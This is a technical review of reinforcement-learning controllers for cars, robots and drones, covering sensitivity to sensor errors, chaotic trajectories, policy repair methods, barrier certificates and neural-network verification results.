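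In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested whether it helps to limit a policy's slope, meaning how sharply its action changes with its readings. They trained policies to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. An ordinary network learned sharp boundaries at which the motor's push reversed direction. Another network had a structure that capped its slope at 4. With accurate, immediate readings, the two performed almost equally well, with total rewards of −153 and −157. With readings 0.1 s old, the ordinary policy could no longer keep the pendulum upright, but the capped one could. Small errors in the readings, chosen to do the most harm, had the same effect.

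A cap can also be too low. A cap of 3 harmed performance even without errors, because the best way to swing up a pendulum involves abrupt changes. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) makes the more general point that no single cap suits every region of the input space. Computing L exactly is also intractable for large networks, so designers cap an upper estimate instead, and if that estimate is loose, the policy ends up flatter than they intended. When Barbara and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Pong, two designs with loose estimates never learned to win at caps of 20 or below.

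L also describes the worst direction of error, and policies can be far more sensitive to one sensor than to another. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant offset to one reading at a time for a simulated hopping robot, whose average reward without errors was 3,548. An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angle did not lower the reward, which was 3,584, but the same offset in the torso's turning speed cut it to 415. The loss was also far from proportional to the offset. For turning speed, an offset of 0.2 left a reward of 3,396, and 0.3 left 1,627.

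Even a tight limit on the action does not limit the consequences. When the true gap is 40 m, only full braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in time, and a car that brakes at 4.9 m/s² hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s.

### How small differences grow

The controller runs in a closed loop, so the effect of one slightly wrong action can die out or grow, even without further sensor errors.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured which of these happens. They used three leading algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3, to train policies for seven simulated tasks. The three simple tasks are moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and a flat, two-legged "cheetah" has to run. They trained each combination three times,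 and the policies performed well.

They then shifted the state by 0.0001 in each dimension and compared the shifted trajectories with the original over 1,000 steps. This shift is a tenth of a millimetre for a position and about 0.006 degrees for an angle, which is less than many real sensors can resolve. They rescaled the shifts every ten steps to keep measuring how small differences grow, and repeated the procedure from 20 starting states.

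If two trajectories start a small distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d₀ · e^(λt).

The number λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. If it is negative, the trajectories come together again and the effect of the error dies out. If it is positive, the distance between them grows by the same factor at each step until they have little in common. Each independent direction in which the state can differ has its own exponent, and the sum of these exponents shows whether a small cloud of nearby states grows or shrinks in volume. A positive maximal exponent with a negative sum indicates chaos, in which trajectories separate quickly but stay within a limited region.

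Without any control, the exponent λ was zero in all seven tasks, so the policies caused any growth or shrinkage of differences. Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 were stable in the three simple tasks, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three algorithms were chaotic in the standing, walking and running tasks. For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ was 0.16. Read as a rate per step, this doubles a difference about every four steps and increases it from 0.0001 to 1 in about 57 steps.

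Rewards also converged again in the simple tasks, but in the four harder ones a tiny shift could change the total considerably. In one example, Young and Pugeault tilted the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The rewards stayed together for about 50 steps and then separated, and some trajectories ended with a much lower total than others.

### Training a policy to limit the growth

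Young and Pugeault also tried to remove this sensitivity through training. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of the policy's actions. The model includes randomness, so repeated predictions from the same starting point differ. Young and Pugeault had it make three predictions from each starting point and added the spread among them to the quantity that training minimises. The policy was therefore trained both to earn a high reward and to keep the results of its actions predictable.

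| Task | Reward, standard | Reward, modified | Exponent, standard | Exponent, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Pole balancing | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Pole swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Standing | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walking | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Running (walker) | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Running (cheetah) | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

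*Results of Young and Pugeault for Dreamer V3 with and without the added term, averaged over three training runs. The highest possible reward is 1,000.*

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. For standing, a difference now takes about 140 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1, up from about 55. For walking, it takes 66 steps, up from 57, which is a small gain for predicting where the robot will be.

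In a second test, they added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The modified policies earned clearly more reward than the standard ones in four tasks and about the same in the other two, standing and cheetah running. These results do not match the changes in the exponents well. Standing had by far the largest fall in its exponent among the six tasks but no clear gain under noise, while swing-up gained under noise although its exponent had risen. Some of this may be chance, since there were only three training runs per task. The exponent, which describes tiny differences, may also be a poor predictor of how well a policy performs under large and continual ones.

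### Why diverging trajectories can be safe

A chaotic policy can still be safe, because safety depends on whether its trajectories stay among recoverable states, not directly on how far apart they are. Two walking robots that start in almost the same state may be out of step a few seconds later, yet both still be upright. When Dreamer V3 balanced the pole, its trajectories separated and wandered but stayed in a region of high reward, and the policy earned 979 out of 1,000.

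A policy with a negative exponent can still be unsafe. For example, if a policy never brakes, all its trajectories end at the same obstacle, and a small difference in the starting gap does not prevent the crash.

Divergence limits prediction. If two states are too close for the sensors to distinguish but lead to different positions 60 steps later, the sensor readings can't be used to predict which position the robot will reach. Near the edge of the recoverable states, one state may lead to a fall and the other to a near miss, so good average performance is weak evidence about what will happen on the next run.

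### The worst error within a bound

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled worst-case measurement errors mathematically in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of each next state, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Their state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of the observations that could occur in each true state s. An imaginary opponent picks the most harmful observation from this set. The policy acts on that observation, but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state. For a car at 42 m whose sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m, B(s) contains every reading from 39 m to 45 m.

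For a fixed policy, one can calculate which observations would reduce its reward the most and how much reward it would still earn. Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues proved that one does not always exist. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is at least as good as every other in all states. With measurement errors, the same observation can come from states that require different actions, so improving a policy in one state may make it worse in another.

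This conflict is mild for the car. At a reading just under 45 m, the true gap may be just under 42 m, and waiting for another reading would take the car past the 40 m limit. To be safe against every permitted error, the car must brake at readings of 45 m and below. But at a reading of 45 m the true gap could also be 48 m, in which case the car stops 8 m short. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the conflict is so severe that the policy that is best with correct observations gets no reward under the worst errors. A policy that acts at random does better because the opponent cannot influence its choices.

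The analysis covers policies that use only the current observation. A policy with memory can average out noise by comparing successive readings, but it cannot detect a constant bias this way. At 20 m/s, distance readings that are all 3 m too long still fall by 2 m per step, as correct readings would.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. The loss of expected reward is at most α · D, where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted error can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

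α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max,

with R_max the largest reward, in absolute value, for a single step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, α is about 19,800, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.005. It gives a good reason to keep a policy's actions steady under small errors, but it is far too loose to certify most real controllers.

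### Training with imperfect observations

Zhang and colleagues tried to prepare simulated robots for measurement errors by perturbing the observations in half or all of the training steps, but the policies often learned very little. Their own method uses correct observations in training. For each state, it estimates how much the worst permitted error could change the action, and adds a penalty for that change to the training objective.

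| Robot | Training | No errors | Random errors | Worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | Half of steps perturbed | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper | Penalty for changed actions | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker | Half of steps perturbed | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| Walker | Penalty for changed actions | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
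| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Half of steps perturbed | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid | Penalty for changed actions | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

*Average rewards reported by Zhang and colleagues for one training algorithm, PPO, and one of two ways of calculating the penalty.*

Random errors barely affected the ordinary policies, while carefully chosen errors of the same maximum size removed around 80% of their reward. A test with random noise is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. With the penalty, the humanoid lost only 8% of its reward under the worst errors found, but the hopper still lost 60%. There may be worse errors that the search did not find.

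Other work also suggests that ordinary noise has mild effects but is difficult to train with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared learned controllers with a classical one under combined measurement noise and disturbances. Squared tracking errors rose by only 7.6% to 10.5%, and the classical controller remained the most accurate, though it needed more control effort. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier pole-balancing experiments in which noise in the observations or in the motion of the system did much more harm than noise in the actions. Policies trained with observation noise did worse than those trained without it, even when the test included noise.

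### Robustness to several kinds of error

A policy that withstands one kind of error may fail under another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues compared 14 methods designed for robustness with 6 standard ones under 220 altered conditions, such as stronger gravity, different body proportions or weaker motors. On a scale where random actions typically score 0 and an expert scores 100, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes. Under the most severe changes, both groups scored lower and the lead shrank to 5.1 points.

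In further tests, domain randomisation did best against changed physics and late commands. A method that trained against worst-case observations and had a memory of 100 steps did best against errors in observations and actions. Balance depended heavily on timing. When commands reached a hopping robot one or two control steps (8 to 16 ms) late, even the strongest robust methods lost about two-thirds of their score. Several changes at once did more damage than any one of them alone.

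A policy can also score highly under altered conditions and still breach its specification. Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer under conditions outside its training range, with a limit on how far its joints could move towards their end stops in each episode. Two policies each succeeded 99.6% of the time, but one stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

### Drones with degraded positioning

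*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated delivery drones trained to keep apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. The drones follow fixed routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone slows down, speeds up or holds its speed, based on its own position and the positions other drones broadcast. A positioning error can therefore corrupt everything a drone knows about the traffic around it.

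The first stage of training used accurate observations. The second stage replaced up to half of the observations with estimates of the worst case within fixed bounds of 60 m in each position coordinate, 2 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading. The reward still depended on the true positions. One penalty discouraged the policy from acting differently on corrupted and accurate observations, and another kept it close to the original policy when observations were accurate. Both penalties were necessary. Without the second penalty, near collisions were frequent even with perfect positioning, presumably because a policy can satisfy the first penalty by responding too little to any observation.

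The original policy had almost no near collisions as long as no more than about 25% of observations were corrupted. For the retrained policy, that limit was about 35%. When 95% were corrupted, the original policy had about 18 near collisions per episode and the retrained one about 5. Robust training thus let the drones tolerate more corrupted observations and reduced near collisions beyond that limit, but 5 per episode is still far from safe. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their method only with the original policy, so the results do not show that it works better than other kinds of robust training.

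The test also favoured the policy in one important respect, because each second's observation was corrupted independently of the others. At a rate of 35%, only about one in 190 sequences of five observations is entirely corrupted, so a drone soon gets an accurate observation and can correct its speed. Real positioning errors often persist or drift slowly in one direction, and Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink as errors become more persistent. They also did not simulate delays or lost broadcasts.

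## When retraining the controller is not a sufficient remedy

Robust training reduced the drones' near collisions but did not end them. Engineers who know that a policy has a fault will naturally try to repair it, by retraining it or editing the network directly. There are five reasons to doubt that policy repair is enough to make run-time checks of commands unnecessary. The operator may be unable to change the policy, or may lack the time and computing power to do so. A repair can also create new faults, comes with no guarantee, and takes too long to help in the seconds before a collision. There are strong objections to some of these reasons, and two earlier repair methods help in judging them.

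### Turning interventions into training data

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a policy that already runs alongside a safety controller. At each step, the safety controller uses a model of the system to check whether, after the policy's proposed action, some sequence of further actions would keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety controller substitutes an action that passes this check.

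The simplest repair is to train the policy to imitate the combined behavior of the policy and the safety controller. The researchers ran the two together, recorded each state and the action the system carried out, and adjusted the policy's weights to reproduce those actions. They repeated this with each new policy until the safety controller no longer intervened.

A policy that imitates the safety controller also picks up its drawbacks, such as abrupt braking. A second procedure therefore keeps the repaired policy close to the original. It shifts the safe trajectories slightly so that their actions are closer to what the original policy would have chosen, while ensuring that the trajectories remain safe. It then trains the policy on the shifted trajectories and repeats the process until the difference from the original stops shrinking.

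One test used Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but broke a newly imposed speed limit there. Simple imitation and the second procedure both produced a policy that obeyed the limit, but it took 89.3 steps after imitation and 84.9 after the second procedure.

In the other test, a simulated car drove round a roundabout at 8 m/s and met a patch of ice with no grip. The original policy slid out of its lane and stayed out. Both repaired policies returned to the lane without help, but the one trained by simple imitation slowed to 2.4 m/s, while the one from the second procedure never fell below 5.2 m/s. When the researchers removed the ice, the imitating policy steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly left the lane on the inside, while the other policy stayed in its lane. The original policy had learned from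 recorded human driving, but the repair works on any network whose weights the engineer can adjust.

### Searching for corrected trajectories

*AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) searches for corrections instead of using a safety controller. The method computes the robustness score of each recorded run. If a score is negative, the method finds when the violation began and ended, then looks for a patch, a short sequence of replacement commands that begins no later than the violation does. In the running example, a patch might start full braking at a gap of 42 m instead of 38 m.

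A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, searches for patches that raise the robustness score while changing the original commands as little as possible. The software then reruns the system with the patch in place, using the original controller before and after it, and repeats the procedure if a new violation appears. Once the whole run is safe, it is added to the training data, and the engineers retrain the controller.

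The search usually returns several patches, some safer and some closer to the original commands. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among them, using six controllers, two each for cruise control, engine fuel control and a water tank. These controllers were small networks trained on examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

| Controller | Original | Patch with smallest safety margin | Patch with smallest change | Random safe patch |
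|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

*Share of 1,000 test runs that met the safety requirement before and after repair, as reported by Lyu and colleagues.*

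The best choice for each controller improved safety for all six. But each way of choosing made two of them less safe, and in the worst case the share of unsafe runs rose from 2.6% to 24%. An engineer would therefore have to test several repaired versions before using any of them.

### When the operator cannot change the policy

Both methods need access to the network's weights. A company that buys a robot may receive only a black-box policy, whose inputs and outputs it can see but whose internals it cannot read or change.

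Lack of access to the weights is rarely a permanent obstacle to repair. The supplier has the weights and can carry out the repair, and Zhou and colleagues did not need the original training data, so any firm with the weights could do it. The operator could also train a copy of the policy from recorded inputs and outputs and then repair the copy, but the copy would be a new policy with its own gaps. A supplier's update may take weeks to arrive. In the meantime, an operator who knows about a fault may only be able to correct the actions from outside or stop using the machine.

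### Time and computing power

AutoRepair took an average of between 172 and 632 seconds to correct one unsafe run. Each controller had 192 to 1,800 unsafe runs, so the search alone took between 14 hours and almost 12 days of computing per controller, even though the largest networks had only three layers of 30 neurons.

Some newer repairs need no training. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, that directly edited the weights of Pi0.5, a general-purpose robot model. The agent looked for a pattern of internal activity that marked a recurring failure, such as a gripper hovering above a bell without pressing it. It then rewired two almost inactive neurons so that the pattern triggered a corrective movement. Each fix changed about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion weights.

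Three of five fixes clearly worked in new simulated scenes. The success rate rose from 56.5% to 70.5% at hitting a block with a hammer, from 87.3% to 96.7% at pressing the bell, and from 67.7% to 84.4% at putting objects into a basket. It did not improve significantly on the other two tasks. The hammer fix took four attempts. The method requires access to the weights and a failure that recurs in a recognisable form.

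The computation needed for a repair is therefore a weak argument against it, and is likely to become weaker. The amount of testing needed is harder to reduce. As calculated earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 episodes takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. If a repair could have changed the policy's behaviour anywhere, the engineers have to run such a test again.

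### New faults where the policy used to work

A network uses the same weights in many situations, so adjusting them to correct one action can change others. For example, in *AeroRSI* (2026), a project on drones that navigate by camera and spoken or written instructions, a policy trained only on corrections starts turning too often on the rest of the flight because the corrections contain many turns.

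Coelho and Solowjow counted the side effects of their edits. The hammer edit fixed 41 scenes and broke 13, or about 12% of those in which the robot had previously succeeded. The basket edit fixed 121 and broke 37, or 11%. The bell edit fixed 29 and broke only one. Even a tiny edit can have wide effects, although some of the broken scenes may have been so delicate that any small change would have made the robot fail.

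Engineers can limit such damage by continuing to train on what already works. *AeroRSI* trains the policy to reproduce its current actions wherever they need no correction. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for extending what robots can do, draws equally on the original demonstrations and the corrective data. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) addresses the related problem that a complete recording of a failure and recovery also includes the mistakes that led to the failure. It trains only on the segments in which a separate skill successfully repaired the situation.

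In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) went further by requiring the repair to preserve what already worked. Their simulated underwater vehicle had to stay within a set range of distances from a pipe, and they divided its starting positions into 2,000 regions. Verification software proved the controller safe in 141 regions, and test runs exposed failures in 896. The remaining 963 had neither a proof of safety nor a known failure.

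Their algorithm, ISAR, makes small random changes to the weights and favours those that raise the robustness score in a failing region. It rejects any change that causes a failure in the test runs from a protected region. ISAR repaired 730 (81.4%) of the 896 failing regions, and all 141 proofs still held. The same search without protection also repaired 730 regions, but the proofs for nine protected regions no longer held. However, test runs found no failures in those nine regions, so this is weaker evidence of new faults than the results of Lyu and colleagues. In a second task, Mountain Car, ISAR repaired only 23.5% of the failing regions.

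A careful engineer can therefore greatly reduce the risk of new faults, but only in situations that the tests or proofs cover. Lin and colleagues found isolated failures in trained policies, and failures like these can lie between the covered situations.

### A repair without a guarantee

Like the original training, retraining does not guarantee that a controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues trained cruise controllers for another 200,000 steps to remove known faults. In some runs the reward fell sharply, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test. Their method, ReachECO, instead traces a failed safety proof back to earlier actions that could prevent the violation, and changes the policy only at those points.

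Engineers can verify the policy after repairing it. When Lu and colleagues did so, the number of proven regions rose from 141 to 173, which was still fewer than one in ten. The software needed almost four minutes per region on average, or about 130 hours of processor time for a complete check. For simple enough systems, a repair can come with a full proof, but the proof covers only the conditions it assumed, and these can change after the machine goes into service.

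### What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate proves safety without following every possible trajectory. It is a function B that gives each state x a number and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λ · B(x) for every state that is not unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1

Under the last condition, if B is zero or negative at one control step, it is also zero or negative at the next, and therefore at every later step. Since B is positive in all unsafe states, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

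Suppose a policy brakes fully from the first step, and the car may start only in states where the gap is at least the stopping distance. Let B be the stopping distance minus the gap, or v²/10 − d. At 20 m/s with a gap of 42 m, B is 40 − 42 = −2. Braking reduces the stopping distance and the gap equally, so B stays at −2 until the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. This satisfies the last condition with λ = 1. If the car reached the obstacle while still moving, d would be zero and B would be positive.

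Suppose a crate falls onto the road 10 m in front of the obstacle. The car hits the crate after 32 m, at 8.9 m/s, although B is still −2. The certificate is still correct for the original obstacle, but it no longer shows that the car is safe.

### Repairing a certificate near a new obstacle

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for policies trained with deep reinforcement learning. Its method leaves the policy and its certificate unchanged outside a box around the new obstacle. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width. Inside the box, the method tries up to three kinds of repair, starting with the one that needs the least computation and ending with the one that needs the most.

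The method first keeps the policy and looks for a new certificate. The certificate is itself a neural network, and the method changes only its last layer. That layer outputs a weighted sum, so at any fixed state the three conditions become linear inequalities in the weights. The software checks them on a grid of states, with an extra margin to cover the states between grid points. Finding suitable weights is then a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

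If no suitable weights exist, the policy itself may be steering into the obstacle. The method then adjusts the policy within the box to reduce the remaining violations, solves the linear program again, and repeats. If this also fails, it trains a new policy and certificate from scratch, but only for the box.

Separate proofs for the inside and outside of the box do not by themselves prove the whole system safe, because a trajectory can cross the border. The method therefore computes which states can enter or leave the box in one control step and checks that the last condition holds across the border. If it does, the two certificates together prove that the system avoids both the old and the new obstacles.

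The researchers tested the benchmark control problems B1 and B2, Mountain Car, and a pendulum. They added five obstacles to each, one at a time, at random locations. For comparison, they retrained the policy and certificate from scratch for the whole system, with a two-hour limit.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
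| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s each |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s, then 11 s each |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s each |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 83–86 s each |

*Times reported by Lv and colleagues, including the final check of the repaired certificate.*

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Lv and colleagues put the average time at tens of seconds, but the mean over all 20 cases is 99 seconds because the first pendulum repair took over 15 minutes. The median is 29 seconds. Later repairs were mostly faster because they could start from the previous repair instead of the original certificate. On Mountain Car and the pendulum, starting from the original certificate each time never worked without local retraining.

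Full retraining succeeded in only three of the 20 cases, each with a single new obstacle. Local repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast in those three, which gives the reported average of 17.3. The average leaves out the 17 cases where full retraining failed, so in one sense it understates the advantage of local repair. But retraining from scratch is a weak baseline, since an engineer would more naturally start from the existing policy.

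After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original policy. Some loss is expected because the system must now avoid places it used to pass through. Repair also depends on the size of the box. On Mountain Car, a box at 60% of the default scale left too little room for any repair to succeed, while repair with a box at 140% required local retraining and took over 400 seconds.

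The proof applies only when the system's state, the obstacle's position and the laws of motion are known exactly. If the maximum error in these is known, Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe region to allow for it, but they did not test this. The four systems are also small. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, so for most robots the conditions would have to be checked in a different way.

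### Repair compared with continual intervention

Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield, a safety filter that checks the policy's actions during every run and replaces unsafe ones. They ran each system 200 times and measured the total computing time for repairs, checks and interventions.

| System | Interventions by the shield | Computing time, shield | Computing time, repair | Successful runs, shield | Successful runs, repair |
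|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,354 | 573 s | 96 s | 97% | 100% |
| B2 | 389 | 159 s | 115 s | 99% | 100% |
| Mountain Car | 2,360 | 1,010 s | 379 s | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 5,789 | 1,841 s | 1,102 s | 100% | 100% |

*Results of Lv and colleagues over 200 runs with three new obstacles.*

Repair also earned a higher average reward on all four systems. Its advantage in computing time depends on the number of runs, because a repair takes the same time however often the system meets the obstacle. With one new obstacle, and assuming the shield's average computing time per run, repair takes less total time after about 50 runs on B1 and 133 on the pendulum. If someone removes the obstacle before then, the shield takes less. Lv and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only for lasting, local changes, such as a rockfall in a mine that the same vehicles pass every day.

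### When there is no time for a repair

Total computing time is a poor guide to whether a remedy arrives soon enough. The fastest repair by Lv and colleagues took 10.9 seconds, in which the car in the running example travels 218 m. The car has to start braking 40 m from the obstacle, so it would have to detect the obstacle about 258 m away to finish the repair in time.

Some methods change a policy during use. *FAR* (2026), a method for robots that retry failed tasks, updates the policy after a failure so that the next attempt is more likely to succeed. This helps a robot that has missed an object, but not a car that has crashed. A car could instead stop before it crashes and wait for its policy to be repaired, but stopping it would require overriding the policy, which is a form of run-time correction.

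Lyu and colleagues correct whole recorded runs because, they argue, blocking a single action at run time does not prevent a violation. This is true of a monitor that acts only at the last step before a collision, but not of one that blocks the faulty action itself. Such a monitor also has to be fast. In the roundabout test by Zhou and colleagues, the policy took 0.0003 seconds to choose an action, while the safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to solve its equations. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds, so on a real road the correction would have come 13 steps late.

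Repair is the better choice when a fault or obstacle will persist, affects a small part of the system's range and leaves time for testing. A sudden obstacle, a short-lived disturbance or an undiscovered fault leaves no time for this, and only a sufficiently fast run-time correction can prevent the violation. A monitor can also prevent accidents while engineers prepare a repair. It should stay in place afterwards, because the repaired policy may still have undetected faults.

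## Why proving a controller safe in advance is difficult

Undetected faults would matter much less if engineers could prove, before a machine goes into service, that its policy has none. Such a proof covers every allowed starting state, so it rules out even the isolated failures that many tests can miss. Verification software can already produce these proofs for small controllers on simple systems, but not for most of the policies that drive cars or move robots, partly for mathematical reasons.

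### Following a set of states around the loop

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the closed loop, rather than the single state followed in a test run. It starts with a set that contains every allowed starting state. It then works out which actions the policy could choose in those states, uses the laws of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory from the starting set reaches one.

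Suppose the car starts with a gap between 49 and 52 m and a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, and its policy holds speed until the gap is 42 m or less, then brakes fully. After one control step, the gap is between 47.0 and 50.1 m. After four, it is between 41.0 and 44.4 m. The policy now brakes in one part of this set and holds speed in the other, so the software splits the set at 42 m and follows both parts.

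The software also has to check the motion between control steps. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 2 m in 0.1 s, so it could hit a pole between two safe positions.

Most proofs cover a fixed number of steps, but some extend to all time. To extend a proof this way, Kresse and colleagues check whether the set of states the system can reach at one step lies entirely within the set for the step before. If it does, later steps cannot reach any new states.

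### How the enclosing set grows

Exact sets quickly become too complicated to compute, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes, which is called over-approximation. After one step, the car's box includes a state with a gap of 50.1 m and a speed of 20 m/s. No car can be in that state, because one that started with a gap of 52 m at 20 m/s would now have a gap of 50.0 m. Over-approximation is safe because the box leaves out no real state, but the extra states can make a proof fail.

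A system with a single number x as its state shows how badly this can go. At each step the controller chooses u = −x, and the next state is

x′ = x + u.

Suppose a controller sets u = −x and the next state is x + u, which is therefore always 0. If x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], then u is also in [−1, 1], and naive interval arithmetic adds the two ranges to get [−2, 2]. It ignores that u is always the opposite of x, so it allows impossible combinations such as x = 1 with u = 1. The next step gives [−4, 4], and after ten steps the interval is [−1024, 1024], although the true state has been zero since the first step.

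One remedy is to divide the starting set into smaller pieces. With 100 pieces of width 0.02, each piece leads to [−0.02, 0.02] after one step. But using 100 pieces per variable requires 100 million pieces for four variables and 10²⁴ for twelve.

The other remedy is to track how u depends on x. A neural network has no formula as simple as −x, but software can often find two straight lines that enclose its output. If the output always lies within 0.1 of −x, then x′ lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Modern tools combine both remedies and use polynomials with an error margin to enclose the machine's motion.

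### What theory rules out

Many policies are ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Checking a property of such a network means determining whether any input in a given range makes the output break a given condition. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete (cited in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Such an input is easy to check once found, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

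A benchmark described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows where the difficulty comes from by turning logic puzzles into ReLU networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Two more neurons per variable can check that its value is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly check every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. The largest puzzles in the benchmark have 100 variables, which gives about 10³⁰ combinations.

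That result concerns a single pass through the network. In a closed loop, each output affects the next input, and the laws of motion add further difficulties. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that exact reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as a car does when it changes gear. This means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every such system, however long it runs.

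Neither result rules out a proof for a particular controller. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Undecidability applies to exact answers for a whole class of systems. Tools that over-approximate avoid it because they may answer "unknown".

### Results from the verification competitions

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved, but they still fail on some problems. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests them on networks alone rather than whole control systems. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem. On a set of deliberately difficult image classifiers,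 the best tool solved only 63.3% of the problems.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition, and the winner solved 3,164. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI. If a new tool built this way can come so close to winning, a shortage of programmers is probably not what limits verification.

ARCH-COMP has a category for neural networks in a closed loop, which is much closer to what a robot or car needs. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers had at most 12 inputs.

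| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller starting set only |
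| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No result | Smaller starting set only |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | Smaller starting set only | No proof | No result |

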